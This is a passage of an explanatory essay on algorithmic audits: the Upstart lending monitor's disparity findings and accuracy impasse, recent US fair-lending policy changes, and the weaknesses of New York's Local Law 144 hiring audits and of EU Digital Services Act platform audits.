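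Upstart later described the result too favourably. In the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), Upstart's head of government affairs welcomed confirmation that the model did not "include variables that implicate race, national origin, sex, or age". But the inputs predicted age well, and for race and sex the monitor had found only that individual inputs were unlikely to be close proxies.

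### The gap in approvals

A model without proxies can still have a disparate impact, so the monitor also applied the three-step test that US courts use. It began by dividing each group's approval rate by the rate of a comparison group, such as non-Hispanic white applicants. It investigated further if this ratio was below 0.90 and the difference was too large to be due to chance. Relman Colfax argued that a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule's 0.80 makes sense for an automated model, because its developers can measure the effects of a change before they adopt it.

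In data from early 2021 and in later data, only the approval-rate ratio for Black applicants fell below the 0.90 threshold. The exact figure is confidential under the agreement. Women were also approved at a lower rate than men, but their ratio was above the threshold. Differences in interest rates were too small to count under the monitor's rules.

Upstart's analysis of the same quarter also showed a ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants, although the company said none of its tests had found unlawful discrimination. In a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities".

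The monitor did not adjust these rates for creditworthiness. If it had compared only people with the same credit score, it would have assumed that the score was necessary, when a different score might predict repayment just as well with less disparity. Because the rates were unadjusted, a ratio below 0.90 did not prove that Upstart had broken the law.

The gap also depends on the rest of the decision system. Upstart's model predicts default and early repayment, a second program turns the predictions into an interest rate, and the bank rejects the application if the rate exceeds its maximum. A bank with a low maximum will reject people who could get a high-interest loan from another bank. The same predictions can produce a gap in approvals at one bank and a gap in prices at another. The monitor used a bank with the highest maximum on the platform, so approval gaps at other banks could have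 been larger.

For the second step, the monitor assumed that predicting repayment is a legitimate business need.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

For the third step, the search for an alternative, the monitor retrained the model many times with different sets of inputs and training settings, then calculated each version's accuracy and approval ratios. It would not recommend a version that pushed another group's ratio below 0.90, but it would tolerate small drops that left the ratio above that level. For example, it might accept a model that raised the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowered the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

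The third report concentrates on two alternatives. The table compares them with the model Upstart was using.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or more |
| Increase in average prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in number of loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

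Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, so under either alternative its fee income would rise while its partners' profits would fall. The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exact, which biases the comparison against any alternative. The monitor knew this assumption was false, because all three models overestimated defaults in the data it checked. Nobody could fully correct the figures, because Upstart had no repayment records for people it had refused.

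Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default. Model 4 missed more of them, although it wrongly labelled fewer reliable borrowers as likely defaulters. Relman Colfax, the monitor, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to its current model and every later update.

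### The impasse over accuracy

The method needed a rule for how much accuracy an alternative may lose, and the parties could not agree on one. Upstart measures a model's errors on several parts of its data held back from training. Suppose the existing model's errors on five parts are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on each.

The existing model's average error is 500, with a standard error of about 7 points. The monitor would accept the alternative, because its average of 505 is within 7 points of 500. Upstart would compare the models on each part separately and reject the alternative, because it is worse on every part. For Upstart's real model, the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points, so Model 2 met the monitor's standard and Model 4 did not.

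Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out which model is more accurate, because some parts of the data are harder for any model to predict. But it doesn't show whether the difference matters to the business. Upstart usually replaces a model only if the new one reduces the error by at least one point, so it treats some differences as too small to act on. Its existing model was also optimised for this measure, and Relman Colfax warned that a company that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt a less discriminatory model.

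The monitor's range also has a weakness. It narrows as more measurements go into the average, because the standard error shrinks, but the amount of error the business can tolerate stays the same. With the 15 parts that Upstart normally uses, the range would be about 5 points instead of 10, and Model 2, at 4.8 points, would only just have passed.

The monitor trained two simpler models on loans made before December 2018 to see whether small differences in error last. On held-back loans from the same period, the less discriminatory model's error was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was 0.4 points worse. This supports the monitor's view that differences of this size may disappear in use, but it is one experiment on loans from one quarter. The monitor had also used data from the later period to choose the inputs, which may have helped the less discriminatory model.

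Upstart argued that the monitor's rule would reduce accuracy too much for a company that depends on money from banks and investors, who could leave if loans performed worse than expected. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024) also reports the company's claim to approve 116% more Black applicants than a more traditional model would. Even if this is true, a comparison with older models can't show whether Upstart could narrow the gap further while still meeting its business needs, which is the legal test.

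The law did not settle the dispute. Under federal guidance at the time, the test was whether a lender could reasonably achieve its aim "as well" by less discriminatory means. Some courts required an "equally effective" alternative, while others required only one that served the lender's needs. Relman Colfax thought a court might well accept its approach but conceded that one could side with Upstart. Kareem Saleh, who runs a company that tests lending models for fairness, told American Banker that "reasonable people could disagree".

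An explanation of the model could not have settled it either, because even a perfect account of how every input affects every score would not show how many points of error a lender can accept. To decide that, the parties needed repayment records, a forecast of how the models would perform on future applicants, and a judgement about what the law requires. An explanation of the existing model also could not have shown that Model 2 was possible. The monitor discovered this by training and testing other models, and the FinRegLab researchers found better alternatives the same way.

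Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the proxy tests and the 0.90 threshold. It also developed its own method for reducing disparities, in which a second model detects them during training and feeds back corrections. Citing the method's cost, Upstart planned to use it mainly when a ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not check how well the method worked. Upstart also proposed a program that would offer lower rates to disadvantaged applicants, identified partly by neighbourhood, but the monitor and the two groups declined to endorse it or help design it.

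### Fair-lending enforcement since 2025

In the end, the parties and the monitor jointly asked regulators for clearer guidance on less discriminatory alternatives. Federal policy has since moved in the opposite direction. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), Executive Order 14281 directed agencies in April 2025 to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. The OCC, the national bank regulator, deleted references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

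The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under ECOA, went further. On 22 April 2026 it published a rule stating that the Act does not authorise claims of disparate impact, which the regulation had recognised since 1977. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), but the CFPB adopted it largely unchanged. The rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, also restricts credit programs that select customers by characteristics such as race or sex, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* (2026). A program like the one Upstart proposed might therefore need a different design now.

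The change matters most for personal loans, credit cards and other lending outside housing, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans, and some state laws, notably New Jersey's, allow them over other kinds of credit. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is uncertain whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

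For a personal lender, this removes most of the federal pressure to search for something like Model 2. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, so lenders have a reason to test for proxies. But Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB now concentrates on direct evidence of intent. If a model forms a proxy for race during training and nobody at the company knows, there may be no such evidence.

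## Audits that New York and the EU require companies to commission

Upstart agreed to be audited, and two advocacy groups helped choose the monitor. New York City and the EU require some companies to be audited, but both let the company choose and pay its auditor. New York's law covers hiring tools and requires only a few statistics about outcomes. The EU's law covers the largest online platforms and gives auditors a right of access to data and staff, and to explanations of algorithms. The published reports show how much auditors do with these different powers when the company they audit is also their client.

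### What New York's law measures

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. An auditor who helped build the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor, does not count as independent.

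The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. Dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate gives the impact ratio. Suppose that a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 126 of 300 women:

$$\text{impact ratio for women} = \frac{126/300}{200/400} = \frac{0.42}{0.50} = 0.84$$

This ratio is just above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, although other laws against discrimination would apply.

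If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues at Holistic AI, which carries out many of these audits, argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

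New York City's rules don't require anyone to explain the model. Cen and Alur point out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor could do the required calculations from a spreadsheet of applicants' scores and demographic groups, without seeing the tool.

### Few employers publish an audit

Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and transparency notices from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count of only 19 audits in the law's first six months.

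An employer with no published audit report has not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer may conclude that it needs no audit because its recruiters make up their own minds. Wright and colleagues call the absence of a report "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

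*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. New York City keeps no central list, and some employers replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

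### What the New York audits contain

In 53% of the 116 audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of the ratios in their reports were above 0.8. This is compatible with the 53% figure because their 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each. Even if only 4% of ratios are low, a typical report will contain one. With so many comparisons, some of them between small groups, chance will also produce a few low ratios.

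Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the others. Auditors must report how many people they left out for this reason, but they need not report how the tool treated them. Suppose the tool in the example above also processed 60 people who did not state their sex. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 126 out of 360, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.70. If the tool advanced all 60 women instead, the ratio would be 1.03.

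Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits wherever an audit gave the number of unknown applicants. They found that the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. This is a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

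The data in an employer's audit report often had little to do with that employer. An auditor may pool records from several employers, even though each may set its own threshold for the same tool. Several employers' reports on tools from the vendor HireVue appeared to contain results from the same analysis. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data, as 16% of reports did. One such audit used scores from a random number generator, so its ratios contained no information about the tool.

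The impact ratio divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1, but 54% of audits had at least one ratio that did. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, partly because the law lets them leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

Some companies nevertheless made strong claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

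### Auditors' interviews and the state's review

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for a study published in 2024. Auditors described serious difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and interviewees disagreed about who should count as a legitimate auditor. According to Gerchick and colleagues, some auditors also feared that the vagueness of Local Law 144 would let bad actors choose flattering data. The law gives auditors no right to data, so an employer can limit what they see and still publish a valid audit.

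In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, whereas the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These possible breaches of the audit law are not evidence that the companies' tools discriminate, but they suggest that the city was missing most of the violations it looked for.

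Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department handled complaints inconsistently, did little to look for violations itself, and reviewed published audits inadequately. They write for DCI Consulting, another frequent auditor, which would gain business from stricter enforcement. The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

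New York's law and its rules have not changed in 2026, and it is not yet clear whether enforcement has improved. Law firms have told employers to expect closer scrutiny, and in August Cunningham and Witt (2026) still listed the Comptroller's review among the three developments employers most needed to know about. Another was an Illinois law that, since January, has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment and required employers to give notice when they use it.

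### What EU auditors may demand

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, entitles the auditor to all relevant data, entry to premises and answers to questions, and bars the platform from hampering or unduly influencing the audit. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), the auditor also receives "explanations of relevant algorithmic systems" and can ask for testing environments and access to staff. On paper, these auditors have more access than almost any others described so far.

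Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act assess nearly all of a platform's duties under it, including those for recommender systems, the models that select which posts, videos or products each user sees. Article 27 requires platforms to publish the "main parameters" of these systems in plain language, with reasons for their relative importance. An auditor has to judge whether the platform has provided this global explanation. Article 38 also requires platforms to let users choose recommendations that do not depend on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict their interests or behaviour.

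For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The text of Article 37 in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) requires recommendations with any opinion other than "positive".

Accountancy firms do most of the work. Three of the "Big Four" (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, whose reports came out in late 2024, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

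### How the first reports handled recommender systems

Nobody seems to have counted how often auditors tested algorithms themselves across all 19 audits. Two studies give a partial answer for seven social media platforms. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compares the methods auditors reported using to check recommender systems. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) codes four of the audit reports by the kind of evidence each auditor cited. The table combines their findings.

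| Platform and auditor | What the auditor reported doing |
|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | Compared recommendations before and after changing the user's settings |
| Pinterest (EY) | Read documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
| Snapchat (EY) | Took a sample of systems and checked that the company had tested and approved them under its own policies |
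| Facebook (EY) | Checked that the setting was available and easy to find; reviewed the company's description of the system and a sample of changes |
| Instagram (EY) | Nearly the same as for Facebook |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Could not get enough evidence that the settings had worked throughout the period |
| X (FTI Consulting) | Planned to test the systems directly but lacked the resources |

Only YouTube's auditor, EY, reported watching the recommendations change. EY also compared YouTube's code and documentation with the parameters the company had published. YouTube is one of two platforms, out of the seven, for which auditors reported reading code. The auditors may have done more than they reported, because some details are in confidential annexes.

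Even the YouTube test is hard to interpret, because EY did not publish the size of the change. Recommendations also vary from one visit to the next, so an auditor needs to know how many would change anyway before concluding that the setting works. For example, if 40 of 100 recommended videos change when the auditor turns off the use of viewing history, but 35 change when the auditor only reloads the page, the setting has had little effect.

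Solarova and colleagues also noticed that platforms seemed to fare worse when their auditors were candid. KPMG admitted that it could not verify TikTok's settings over the whole period and gave a negative conclusion. EY gave a positive conclusion on YouTube's method of telling minors from adults, writing that it worked "with reasonable accuracy", but published no accuracy figure.

### Auditors' disclaimers and the platforms' definitions

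Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, quotes EY's report on YouTube. EY wrote that it gave no opinion or assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", because algorithms may not work consistently and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Other EY reports contain similar statements, as do KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. Holznagel argues that these possible faults are a reason to examine the algorithms.

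The auditors argue in their defence that the Commission's rules require tests only where an auditor has "reasonable doubts" after other checks. Holznagel replies that research, journalism and whistleblowers had already given them plenty of reasons to doubt. The rules also set only a minimum, so auditors may test a system even if they have no doubts about it.

Auditors often judged platforms by the platforms' own definitions. Under its contract with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law. Meta must not show targeted advertising to a user when it knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is under 18. EY accepted Meta's definition of reasonable certainty, which was based only on the user's stated age and so could not detect a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20.

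Such definitions also affect the explanations that Article 27 requires. TikTok defined "main parameters" as "broad categories of signals". Under this definition, a platform could list "your activity" as a main parameter. That would be true of almost any recommender system, so an auditor who accepts such a vague description cannot show that it is false.

### The second round and X's new auditor

In the second round, published in late 2025, no auditor gave a negative opinion on recommender systems. In the first round, 13% to 25% of opinions in this area had been negative, depending on the duty. These figures come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 reports. KPMG carries out some of these audits, so it has an interest in the regime's reputation, but it does report auditors' comments that many platforms still gave too little detail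 about how they weight different parameters.

Auditors can check a company's internal controls or check directly whether it has met a duty, which accountants call substantive testing. KPMG found that auditors of recommender systems always used substantive testing, alone or combined with checks on controls. This is encouraging, but substantive testing can mean reading documents as well as running the system. The reports also described their methods inconsistently, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better systems and how much from easier tests.

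Of the platforms that have been through two rounds of audits, only AliExpress and X changed auditors. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on how a platform assessed and reduced the risks it poses to society. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing an investigation the Commission had already opened on the same subject, and hired the accountancy firm BDO for the second round.

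BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, following guidance from an association of accountancy firms, as EY, Deloitte and KPMG had in the first round. The firms say the Commission may have evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them. Without a conclusion, the public does not get the auditor's opinion on the duties that regulators are most worried about. X's motive for changing auditors is not public, and other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors regularly. But any platform can now see that it can replace a critical auditor.

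### The charge of audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu popularised the term "audit-washing" in 2022. They argued that an audit that is inadequate or lacks clear standards can falsely assure people that a company meets legal or ethical norms, and so protect practices that deserve criticism. On this view, a weak audit can be worse than none, because people who might have investigated a system may stop looking once it is certified.

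Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, explain why the EU's regime is vulnerable to this. A platform proposes the benchmarks for its own audit, and an auditor who wants better ones can say so in a "positive with comments" opinion. The firm that audits a company's accounts may also audit it under the Act, so a harsh report could put a much larger contract at risk. The Act also lets auditors skip anything they could not audit if they explain why. Before the first reports came out, Terzis and colleagues predicted that auditors would use this provision to avoid difficult questions about a platform's effects on society.

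Their predictions have been fairly accurate. The large accountancy firms dominate, and auditors have adopted platforms' definitions. Auditors have also given no opinion on many questions, though usually because of an investigation rather than because the question was difficult.

However, 19 of the 23 platforms received a negative overall opinion in the second round, even though only 6% of opinions on individual duties were negative. The worst results were for the duty to tell people promptly what the platform has decided about content they reported and how they can challenge the decision, where 43% of opinions were negative. An auditor can check this duty by comparing dates and reading notices, without understanding a model. Auditors paid by platforms seem willing to report failures that are easy to document, so the false reassurance from these audits is probably greatest for algorithms.

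In New York, too, about half of the published audits contain at least one ratio that looks bad for the tool. The greater danger there is that readers take incomplete statistics as proof that a tool is fair.

### Proposed remedies

An accreditation scheme would let an independent body decide who may audit. At present, the platform has to ensure that its auditor and any subcontractors are competent and independent, though it may know the subcontractors only through the auditor. Accreditation would help most in New York, where people disagree about who counts as an auditor. It would have changed little in the EU's first round of audits, since EY and KPMG would surely have qualified.

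Making auditors liable for false assurances gives them a reason to be careful, but they can also protect themselves by saying less. If Albert is right about why firms withhold opinions, more liability alone would produce more disclaimers. Lawmakers would also have to require auditors to reach a conclusion whenever the evidence allows one.

Publishing audit methods lets outsiders find weaknesses. The EU requires platforms to publish the auditor's contract with the report, which allowed Holznagel to show that EY had agreed not to interpret the law. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository, a standard format, version numbers for tools and limits that account for missing data. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who have audited tools under Local Law 144, goes further by setting criteria against which an auditor must reach a conclusion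 and requiring a review of the company's governance and risks before the impact ratios can be trusted.

Regulators can also check the auditors. The Comptroller's review shows the value of a second check, since it found far more possible violations at a few dozen companies than the first review had. Terzis and colleagues suggest that regulators look for audit firms that consistently play down certain risks, and make auditors list every document that a platform refused to hand over. Financial auditors already face such supervision. According to Albert, the UK's audit regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in November 2025 over faked audit evidence, in a case unrelated to X. The EU's transparency rules for financial auditors do not apply to firms that audit only algorithms.

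Under all of these remedies, a company can still replace an auditor it dislikes. Upstart's agreement prevented this by requiring good cause for dismissal. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can either appoint an expert to report on a platform or approve one the platform chooses. Either arrangement would have made it harder for X to change auditors after a critical report.

### Whether an explanation would have changed the findings

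In New York, an explanation of the model would not have changed any of the published ratios, because auditors calculate them without examining the model. It also would not have fixed the audits' main faults, which were missing demographic data, pooled records and absent reports. The audit with random scores is an exception, because an auditor who had to explain the tool would have had to run it.

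However, explanations could have led to other findings. Local Law 144 does not cover age or disability. If an explanation showed that a tool penalises gaps in employment, an auditor would have reason to check how it treats people who have been ill, and the vendor would know which input to reconsider.

Explanations matter more in the EU because the Act requires platforms to publish them, so an inaccurate one may itself be a breach. In a study that Solarova and colleagues cite, researchers created TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as its reason for recommending 34% of the videos these accounts received. An auditor who relied on TikTok's descriptions would have missed this error. An auditor could check an Article 27 explanation in the same way by creating pairs of accounts that differ in one behaviour, such as how long they watch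 sports videos, and measuring whether the recommendations differ as the platform's description implies.

An explanation might also have changed findings about advertising. The Act bans targeting ads by profiling people on sensitive data such as health or political opinions. YouTube's auditor checked that advertisers could not select such categories, and TikTok's checked that the platform blocked forbidden keywords. Neither check would detect a permitted category that acts as a proxy, such as an interest in sugar-free recipes, if it mostly picks out people with diabetes. To find these, an auditor could test how well the permitted categories predict the sensitive ones, as Relman Colfax did with Upstart's inputs.

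An auditor can find some failures using only a phone. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not save a user's choice to see recommendations without profiling. Holznagel notes that the auditor, EY, did not mention the problem, although it could have found the failure by choosing the option, closing the app and reopening it.
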